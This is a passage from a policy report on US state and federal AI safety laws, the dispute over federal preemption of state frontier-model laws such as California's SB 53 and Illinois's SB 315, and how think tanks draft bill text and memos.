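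Republican support for SB 53 shrank as the bill became stronger. In March 2025, three Republicans on a Senate committee voted for the early version and none voted against it, as Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) shows. In July, when the Assembly's privacy committee considered a stronger version, one Republican voted yes and three did not vote. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the 59 Assembly members who supported the final bill, including four Republicans: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez.

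The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives only the totals for the chamber's last vote. The Senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, so Democrats could have cast all 29 votes in favour.

In **New York**, every Republican senator who voted supported the RAISE Act, while Republicans in the Assembly split almost evenly, according to a count the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published at the time. Both chambers voted before Hochul weakened the bill, so at least 45 Republicans supported a stricter law than the one New York now has.

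**Illinois** arguably has the most bipartisan law, and its Republicans helped shape it. Their Senate leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor," according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The sponsors responded by specifying who could do an audit, what it had to cover and how the auditor would protect trade secrets. Capitol News Illinois lists Senate Republicans among those whose concerns the amendments addressed, along with Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The sponsors also delayed the first audits from 2027 to 2028.

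Curran became a chief cosponsor six days after the Senate vote. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists 11 Republican sponsors, including the party's House leader, Tony McCombie. Seven of the eight Republican senators on the list signed on only after the Senate had passed the bill, so their sponsorship did little to get it through that chamber, but it does show that they were happy to be associated with it. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explained the law to constituents without criticising it.

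Even after the changes, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Illinois limited the problem by having auditors check compliance rather than judge whether a model is safe, but the auditors will still have to decide what counts as following a vaguely worded plan.

The Illinois vote is stronger evidence of bipartisan support than cosponsorship of a bill in Congress, because members knew they were making law. Illinois Republicans voted for mandatory audits even though the Democratic majority could have passed the bill without their votes. This meant they were not responsible for the outcome, but they could also easily have voted no, and few did.

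Governor JB Pritzker was more partisan at the signing, after Republican legislators had already voted on the bill. He said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

### A Republican bill in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives who used to work at Google, tried to pass a frontier law in a state that Republicans control. HB 286 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the other states' laws and put most of its duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It had four main parts:

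- Large developers would publish a plan for protecting the public from their models.
- They would also publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could be expected to use.
- They would report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days.
- Whistleblowers could sue.

The child protection plan was a sensible choice for a Republican legislature. Parents who have never heard of a frontier model understand why a chatbot might be dangerous for a teenager, and one bill could address the risks from both. But the plan also made the bill broader and gave chatbot companies a reason to oppose it.

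A House committee approved HB 286 with no votes against. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The office asked for no changes, which left Fiefia little room to negotiate. The bill then died in the Senate.

The letter probably mattered, because Utah's leaders had political reasons to avoid a fight with a president of their own party. But bills often fail in a second chamber, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell whether HB 286 would have passed without the letter. Similar pressure would have had little effect in Illinois, where Democrats run the state and didn't need the president's approval.

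On 23 June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. He will enter the Utah Senate, where his bill died, in 2027. Primary voters had many other things to consider, so the result can't be read as a vote for AI safety. But it shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary comfortably, which may reassure other legislators thinking of sponsoring such a bill.

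In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws. He could reintroduce HB 286 as a senator, but the administration that opposed it will still be in office, and he would need to persuade colleagues who let it die.

### What Texas regulates instead

Texas's AI law has little to do with catastrophic risk. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. It also restricts how government agencies use AI and lets companies test new products under relaxed rules.

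The Texas law has no compute threshold and does not require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Most of its bans depend on intent, so they would rarely apply to a developer that accidentally lost control of a model. The law could apply to someone who deliberately built an AI system to help people commit violent crimes, so it overlaps slightly with efforts to prevent catastrophic misuse.

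An earlier draft of the Texas bill was closer to Colorado's 2024 law, which the National Law Review contrasts with the frontier laws. Colorado regulates "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The Texas sponsor, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, dropped most of the draft's duties for private companies before the bill passed. The Texas law shows that a Republican legislature will regulate some uses of AI, but not that it would accept audits of frontier developers.

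### How ideas pass between states

State legislators can copy one another much more easily than members of Congress can agree on a new text. Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois's SB 315 followed the California and New York laws as part of an effort to build a national standard from the states up. Its sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, filed the bill's first amendment on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May. The chambers could move this quickly partly because legislators in California and New York had already argued over the definitions.

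Copying another state's law also spreads its mistakes. Illinois adopted California's rule that a loss of control counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so both laws leave out cases in which no one is hurt. Any state that copies the Illinois definition will have the same gap.

Lawmakers from both parties have also proposed similar language. Before SB 315 passed, Daniel Didech, the Democrat who sponsored it in the Illinois House, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Like Fiefia's bill, it called for frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish plans for both public safety and child protection. Illinois later enacted SB 315, which covers only frontier models.

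Legislators have several ways to find such ideas:

- **Future Caucus**, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers, has a National Task Force on State AI Policy. Fiefia chairs it with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. Fiefia told Pluribus News in 2025 that worry about a patchwork of state laws was "why we're coming together."
- **A multistate working group** on AI, led by the Connecticut Democrat James Maroney, brought together lawmakers from most states. Capriglione took part. Its members concentrated on automated decisions about people rather than on frontier models.
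- **The National Conference of State Legislatures** serves legislators and their staff from both parties. It tracks AI bills across the country, so a legislator who wants to write one can quickly see what others have tried.

These groups cannot compel a legislature to act. They most help members with little staff, because a state representative with one aide cannot write a definition of "frontier model" from scratch. They also let a Republican hear an idea from another Republican rather than from an advocacy group, which may be why Fiefia's role matters more than the size of the task force.

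Advocacy groups also spread bill language between states. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored California's SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, and later requested changes to the Illinois bill. Conversations among legislators also influenced the Illinois bill, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

State attorneys general also cooperate across party lines. They don't need a new law to do so, because they can investigate companies under their states' consumer protection laws and share the work. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies about harm to children. That December, dozens wrote to the companies about chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They asked for independent audits and procedures for reporting incidents, which the frontier laws also use, but for a different problem.

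In November 2025 Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI task force of attorneys general with OpenAI and Microsoft. The attorneys general get technical help that few states could afford, but they get it from companies they may later have to sue.

### What cities and counties can do

Local governments have little power over frontier models. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois goes further by making all regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State." Both states want room to go beyond federal law but don't give their cities the same room to go beyond state law. There is a practical case for this, because a developer could not reasonably follow a separate safety law in each city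 where people use its model, and few cities could afford the experts needed to enforce one.

Cities and counties can still decide which AI tools they buy and how their employees use them. San José, California, founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to help public agencies make these decisions together. Its members share model policies, contract terms and a standard form on which a vendor describes how its system works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The National Association of Counties has published similar guidance for county officials.

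Buying rules can be effective because a vendor that refuses to answer the questions may lose the sale. A small town has little bargaining power by itself, but a company selling to hundreds of agencies has good reason to fill in a form they all use. But the rules mostly cover privacy, accuracy and bias. A county that follows them might learn whether a chatbot gives residents wrong answers about their benefits, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

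Local governments have much more power over data centres, because they control land use and building permits. In November 2026, voters in several cities and counties decided ballot measures on whether and how companies could build data centres.

A county that rejects a data centre has not required anyone to test a model, protect its weights or report an accident. If enough places refused, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development, which some people who fear advanced AI would welcome. But the shortage would slow careful and careless developers alike, and would do nothing about existing models.

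## Should a federal law override state AI laws?

Most people who want AI safety rules accept that the federal government should help write them. They disagree about what should then happen to state laws on the same subject, and both parties are divided on the question.

Both parties are divided on whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Among Republicans, President Trump and Jay Obernolte want one national rule, but Utah's Doug Fiefia opposes broad preemption and Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, has supported state AI rules. Among Democrats, Scott Peters backed the FRONTIER Act to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the House Democrats' commission on AI criticised the June draft on which the bill was based, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Lori Trahan's July bill would override the states'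 frontier laws, but her November outline would keep the stronger ones.

### Why 99 senators voted the same way

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Democrats called it a "giant gift to Big Tech", according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Commerce Proposes 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

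The senators had different reasons for voting to remove the moratorium. Democrats opposed the moratorium itself. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz that exempted some laws on children and musicians' voices, then abandoned it because she thought the exemptions were too weak. Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Republican leaders wanted to finish the budget bill, which mattered far more to them than the moratorium.

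The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators want states to regulate AI. By 17 November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the yearly defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Trump said that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Blackburn was later among the Republicans pressing for a national framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

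### Trying to override state laws without Congress

Congress did not preempt state AI laws in 2025, so Trump acted by executive order. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. The order also withholds some funding under BEAD, a federal broadband programme, from states whose AI laws are "onerous". The condition applies to funds for purposes other than building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

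An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides the state law. The funding condition can work without a court ruling, because a state may weaken its law to get the money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also argued that states should not punish developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. The framework would still let states enforce general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated sexual images of children.

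The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a third approach on 1 July 2026. It voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides a state law even though Congress never said so, usually because a company could not obey both or because the state law would obstruct the federal law's aims. The FTC can argue that federal law overrides a state's AI law in this way, but a court would decide.

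Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has consistently argued that the administration has no power to preempt state law. Wood (2026), testifying to the House in March for the advocacy group Free Press, said that agencies had no right to use the Telecommunications Act of 1996 against state AI laws, whatever Congress or the White House wanted.

### What have the courts decided?

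No court had ruled on the administration's claims by the end of November 2026. A ruling was most likely in Colorado, where xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 act. But on 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025, so its legislators had doubts before the Justice Department got involved. Utah's frontier bill failed without a court case, after the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader. The administration can evidently pressure states without winning a lawsuit. This works best on legislators who already have doubts or belong to the president's party.

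A ruling on Colorado's act would also have been of limited use to frontier developers. The act dealt with particular uses of AI, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with catastrophic risk, so a judge could strike down one kind and uphold the other.

### The three-year freeze

A federal law would settle most of these arguments, because Congress can clearly override state laws on interstate commerce. Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. He persuaded Trahan, who was alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

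Their June 2026 draft would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included federal requirements for safety plans, incident reports and outside assessment. States would have kept their general laws and rules on how people use AI. Victims could still have sued under the common law (rules that judges have built up through past cases), according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

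Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. The three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their worry is reasonable, because it is hard to separate developing a model from using it. If a state banned chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

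The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. That won over Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws. In a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases, he called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group, also endorsed it.

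### Section 9(b), phrase by phrase

In the text published by the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act's main preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.

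**"New" has two possible meanings.** It could mean obligations that states create after the act passes, which would leave the three existing state laws in force. It could also mean obligations on top of the federal ones, and then states could no longer enforce those three laws. The second reading is more likely, because the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also says that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the summary is not part of the bill. Congress could avoid a lawsuit by naming those laws or deleting the word "new".

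**"Developers" includes companies with no federal duties.** The bill's requirements apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A company with a small model for designing proteins might therefore not have to report incidents to the federal government, and its state could not require reports either. A judge might read the areas more narrowly because their headings include the words "Frontier AI", but the definitions under those headings refer only to "an AI model".

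**Section 9(b) would not expire.** It covers fewer subjects than the June draft, which would have lapsed after three years.

The bill's savings clauses protect general laws, laws on minors, rules for users of AI and rules on government purchases, but these clauses also have limits. A state could regulate companies that use AI only if it imposed no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models. The clause on purchases mentions only state governments, so a city that requires an audit of the models it buys might have to argue that it is acting as a customer, not a regulator.

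The three areas also leave out some subjects. A state could probably still protect whistleblowers at AI companies, because a rule against firing them requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. It might even be able to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's Legislature tried to do in 2025. The clause could therefore override mild state duties but allow a much stricter one. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicted with the rest of the federal act, and the outcome would be uncertain.

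State attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal act, but only under rules that the Commerce Department "may" write, with no deadline. A state could not begin a case over a violation that the federal attorney general was already pursuing, and a later federal case would put the state's case on hold.

### What floor preemption would change

Trahan's outline of 19 November replaces this clause with floor preemption. It can be hard to decide whether the state law or the federal one is more protective. For example, a state might give developers ten days to report an incident but publish the reports, while the federal act gives them 72 hours but keeps the reports confidential. Officials would learn of incidents sooner under the federal act, but the public would learn more under the state law, so a judge could reasonably find either more protective. The answer also depends on whether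 the judge compares whole laws or individual provisions, since a state law might have stronger whistleblower protections but weaker deadlines.

Congress could reduce these disputes by saying who makes the comparison and listing the features that count. Trahan has not yet released the full text of her proposal, so it is not clear whether it will do this.

### One state duty under three designs

California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and Fiefia's Utah bill would have done the same. The table shows what would happen to a state requirement like this, and what would happen if the state shortened the deadline to 48 hours. This assumes the state and federal rules cover the same incidents, and that a court applying the floor would compare their deadlines.

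| Design | 15-day duty | 48-hour duty | Federal duty in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| Section 9(b) | Overridden indefinitely | Overridden indefinitely | Report within 72 hours |
| Floor preemption | Overridden, because 72 hours is stricter | Survives | Report within 72 hours |

None of them would preserve the 15-day duty. A federal floor would still let the state legislature pass a stricter deadline, whereas under Section 9(b) it could only ask Congress to change the federal one.

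The federal reporting duty could also take effect months after California lost the power to enforce its own rule. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel through which developers must report. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the channel might not open until 28 August. If someone stole a model's weights in April, before the channel opened, California could not enforce its rule and the developer would have no federal channel to use. The developer would have to alert law enforcement only if the theft put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

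The gap for safety plans would be longer, because large developers would have a year to publish the plans that the federal act requires, while states would immediately lose the power to require their own. Companies could keep their existing plans online in the meantime, but no law would require them to follow those plans.

### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for preemption is that companies operating nationally have to follow different rules in each state, and that the expense slows useful products without making anyone much safer. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made this case at a debate in Washington on 1 December, as *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports. He said some laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information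 they would need to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance was too difficult.

The first premise is well supported for AI as a whole. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The premise is much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have laws, all very similar. Their heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they put little burden on small businesses. Schruers' example of contradictory rules also came from online safety, a subject that Section 9(b) would mostly leave to the states.

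CCIA has put a figure on the benefits. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate therefore depends on a chain of assumptions:

1. State laws slow the adoption of AI.
2. Preemption would speed it up.
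3. Faster adoption would make the economy more productive.
4. The government would collect more tax as a result.

The assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If faster adoption raised only half as much tax as Wagener expects, the total would fall to about $320 billion, and if it raised none, to about $39 billion. The second step could also be wrong, since some customers may be more willing to buy AI when a law requires someone to check it.

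Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act's effects. It covers preempting state AI laws in general, while Section 9(b) would override only those on three subjects. It also measures gains to the federal budget, not companies' savings on compliance, and leaves out any harm the state laws prevent.

A better argument for a national rule is that the risks cross state lines. A pathogen designed with AI in one state would spread to others, and so would an AI agent that escaped its developer's control. The federal government has intelligence agencies, runs classified tests, and negotiates with foreign countries. State legislatures such as those in California and Illinois lack these resources and powers, yet their laws can shape how a company builds models for everyone.

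Fiefia accepts much of this. At the debate he said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he also plans to bring back his frontier bill in Utah. The two positions are consistent if states should act until Congress does.

The argument shows that Congress should regulate catastrophic risk, but it rules out state regulation only if the states' extra rules would do harm. Those rules could do harm if one state demanded technical details that another required the company to keep secret, or if engineers spent their time on paperwork for several regulators instead of on safety. So far, there is little sign of either problem under the three frontier laws.

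### The case for keeping state laws

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". They can try different rules, and Congress can adopt the ones that work. The FRONTIER Act is some evidence for this, because its yearly audit closely resembles the one in the law the Illinois legislature passed two months earlier.

The comparison with a laboratory is limited because a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. People in Texas also benefit from a safety plan that California requires, which makes it hard to compare states with and without the rule. States can still learn how much an audit costs, whether anyone competent will do one, and which definitions companies find ways around.

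Speed is a stronger reason. Illinois passed its law less than three weeks after the sponsor filed the first amendment, while Congress has discussed frontier AI since 2023. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. His objection applies even more to Section 9(b), which has no end date. If a new danger appeared in 2029, the states could not require disclosures about it, and 41 senators could block Congress from requiring them.

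Supporters of a national rule can answer that the Commerce Department could tighten its minimum requirements for safety plans by regulation, without new legislation, and that the bill requires a review every year. But whether the department would do so depends on who runs it. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected to the June draft because it left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. An administration that dislikes regulation could write weak rules or rarely enforce them, and the states could not compensate.

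The most practical objection is that preemption takes effect when the president signs a bill, but a working system of oversight takes years to build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that nobody yet has the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control or certified assessors. If Congress removed state law first, there could be a period with no effective state or federal rules. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day and one-year deadlines would leave such a gap even if the Commerce Department met them.

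This objection is the hardest to answer, though the problem it raises is the easiest to fix. Congress could leave state laws in force until the federal reporting channel is open and the first safety plans are due. It could also limit preemption to developers that have federal duties. Companies would then have to follow the state laws for another year or so, which they are already preparing to do. Officials who preferred the state laws could delay the switch by not finishing the federal system, so the bill would need a deadline or a way to take them to court.

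### What could the two sides trade?

Preemption has been the main thing Republicans and the industry stood to gain from a safety bill. Trahan's floor would remove much of that benefit, because companies would still have to follow every state law stricter than the federal one. Schruers said at the debate that "preemption for its own sake" was not the aim and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. A floor would create a harmonised approach only if few states passed stricter laws.

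Butler suggested that Congress could make that more likely by matching the strongest protections in any state. He argued that it could then set a common standard and leave the courts to resolve direct conflicts. States would have less reason to pass their own laws. The industry would get more uniform rules, but they would be stricter everywhere.

Companies may become more willing to make that concession. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six governorships from Republicans in November and took full control of six more states, and they think the states may move faster than Congress. If several states passed their own versions of the Illinois law, frontier developers would face more of the patchwork that the industry complains about.

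Congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver safeguards. However, McQue (2026) points out in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump can veto any bill. Trump has demanded a single standard, and a floor would not provide one. A veto would leave the three state laws in force, so Democrats who like those laws can reject Section 9(b) without losing them, while Republicans who want to override them need a bill that Democrats will pass.

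## How do think tanks prepare policy that is ready to use?

Think tanks make a policy ready to use by specifying who should act, under what law, against which companies, by what date and at what cost. Otherwise, a legislator's staff would have to answer these questions. The result may be a complete bill or a memo that officials could follow without new legislation. The wording matters as much as the idea. For example, the FRONTIER Act's effect on existing state laws is uncertain, partly because of the word "new".

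### From a problem to a bill

Think tanks start with a problem narrow enough for one law or order to address. A congressional aide can do little with a request to make AI safe, but a complaint that nobody outside a company checks whether its safety plan is adequate points towards a remedy.

The drafter then has to choose an agency to provide that remedy. Congressional offices kept asking the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wrote a complete AI safety bill, which cabinet department should run the new office it proposed. The Center's staff studied the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and talked to employees of NIST, the government's standards agency. NIST looked like a natural home, but it did not want to enforce safety rules. The staff could hardly have learned this from published research, since agencies rarely write down which duties they don't want. They decided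 that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, also proposed such an office in December 2024.

Next, the think tank checks whether the agency already has the legal power to act. If so, a memo to the agency may be enough; otherwise, Congress has to grant the power. Compulsory tests of AI models, for instance, would need a statute, because the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, depends on developers' consent. The June 2026 House draft would write CAISI into law, building on a recommendation by the 2024 House task force, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

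The definition of who is covered can change a proposal more than any other choice. Suppose a company has no sales but spent $300 million in the past year training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's August proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would cover the company because it counts compute and training costs. The June House draft reserved audits for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), so the company would not be audited. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report incidents but not to hire an auditor.

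A duty also needs a trigger and a deadline, which drafters often borrow from another field. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give developers four business days to tell the government about a material change in how far AI has automated their research. It modeled this on the rule that requires public companies to promptly disclose major events to investors. Borrowing saves work and gives officials precedents to follow, but a developer may not know the day its research became materially more automated, whereas a company knows the day it signed a merger.

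A policy also needs a cost estimate. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Estimates should include smaller costs too, such as court time. When a California bill on AI verifiers seemed likely to complicate lawsuits, legislative analysts noted that a day in court costs the state about $10,500 in staff time.

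Before finalizing the text, the drafter should show it to the agency and to staff from both parties. Aides can then identify any clause that would lose a member's vote while it is still easy to change. In Illinois, the Republican objection about unqualified auditors did not come up until the bill was in committee.

Once a member of Congress agrees to sponsor a think tank's proposal, the member's office normally sends the draft to its chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers put it into proper legal form. The think tank's draft can therefore be rough, and a useful one may be only three pages long.

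The lawyers do not catch every mistake. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the US House of Representatives, numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter. One rule therefore cites "subsection (t) of section 2", which does not exist. The rule needs the twentieth definition, and "t" is the twentieth letter, so the drafters probably changed the letters to numbers and forgot to update the cross-references. A judge could work out the meaning, but a company's lawyers could make the government spend time arguing about it.

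Revision usually continues after the text becomes public. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their June draft for comment from industry, researchers, workers and the public before introducing a bill. An outside group then has to decide which changes to its idea it can accept and which would make it oppose the bill.

### What a charity may say about a bill

Many think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. These charities may lobby, but not as a substantial part of their work, and they may not support or oppose candidates.

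"Substantial" is vague, so most charities can choose a test based on spending instead. Under that test, a charity may spend on lobbying each year up to 20% of the first $500,000 it devotes to its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total limit of $1 million. A think tank that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes could therefore spend up to $250,000 on lobbying, including no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to press legislators.

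For these purposes, lobbying means giving a legislator or an aide a view on specific legislation, including a proposal that nobody has introduced yet. Emailing a model bill to a senator's office and asking the senator to introduce it would normally count.

Several kinds of work do not count:

- **Nonpartisan research.** A report can take a firm position if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition" of the facts for readers to form their own opinion. The charity must make it broadly available and may not directly urge readers to contact legislators.
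- **Requested advice.** A charity can give technical advice to a committee that has asked for it in writing.
- **Advice to agencies.** Suggesting how an agency should write a regulation or carry out an executive order is not lobbying under these rules, because the agency is not passing legislation.

A charity can legally publish a report concluding that compulsory audits would work better than voluntary ones and explaining who should conduct them. Some researchers are more cautious than the law requires and list "considerations" without recommending anything, which leaves a busy aide to do the hardest part, choosing a policy.

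Groups organised under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without these spending limits, as long as the lobbying serves their social purpose, but their donors get no tax deduction. Some organisations run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) group for lobbying.

### A complete bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) presents the Responsible AI Act, a full bill that the group published in April 2025 after a 2024 version. Developers of advanced AI would need permits, which would depend on independent private audits. The bill would also require monitoring of AI hardware, change liability law, create a government office for AI safety and give officials emergency powers.

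The Center published the bill with a two-page summary, a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a policy brief setting out its reasoning. Having separate documents is useful because a member of Congress may read only the two-page summary, while an aide has to know what each section does.

The Center for AI Policy also told offices that they could take one part of the bill or work with the center on a compromise, and that it did not need the credit. That made the text easier for a politician to adopt. An office could use the liability section by itself, but some parts of the bill depend on others. A permit system, for example, would not work without someone to issue the permits.

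The group acknowledged that its bill was more ambitious than what Congress was discussing. It considered the bill close to the minimum needed to protect humanity, and preferred to say so openly. It also offered three smaller policies in a separate action plan for offices that found the bill too ambitious.

Writing a full bill raises questions that a report can leave open. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of the Center, wanted developers to carry insurance against the harm their systems might cause, but the group never found a satisfactory answer to how much the law should require. Too low a requirement would change nothing, while developers might be unable to buy enough insurance to meet a very high one.

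### Memos from outside experts

The Federation of American Scientists has used a cheaper method by helping people who know a subject but have never written for Congress. In 2024 it ran a "policy sprint" on AI legislation. Its *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited applications from academics, lawyers, teachers, labour organisers, business owners and journalists, among others. Successful applicants received $1,500 for each accepted proposal, a mentor on the Federation's staff and help with editing. They were to spend three or four hours a week turning an idea into a proposal of about 1,000 to 3,000 words. The Federation hoped they would then pitch their proposals to congressional staff, but it did not guarantee that anyone would take the proposals up.

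The sprint was broad enough to bring in ideas that a small group of AI specialists might have missed, but as a result most of the work had little to do with catastrophic risk. Of the 15 memos the Federation of American Scientists published, six were about education and two were about health care. The proposals for incident reporting and an early warning system came closest to AI safety in the narrow sense.

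Some of the memos were also more finished than others. The memo on early warning included a budget, a staffing estimate, a home agency and a division of duties, so government lawyers could have turned it into a bill without adding much. Another memo proposed a programme to test AI tools for schools and named the research institute that would run it, but left open whether Congress should write a new bill or add language to an existing one. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published both memos alongside its news on other bills.

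In October 2026 the Federation published a memo by Mingyan Liu that proposed two changes to Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary model reviews. Neither change would require Congress to act. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors to check the government's classified tests, and NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

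The Federation of American Scientists memo names four organisations that could assess the models: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four are federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. Liu argues that the extra cost would be manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and that they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess because their agreements restrict outside work. Government officials would still make the final decision.

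NIST's criteria would describe what a trusted partner does, and NIST would consult the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

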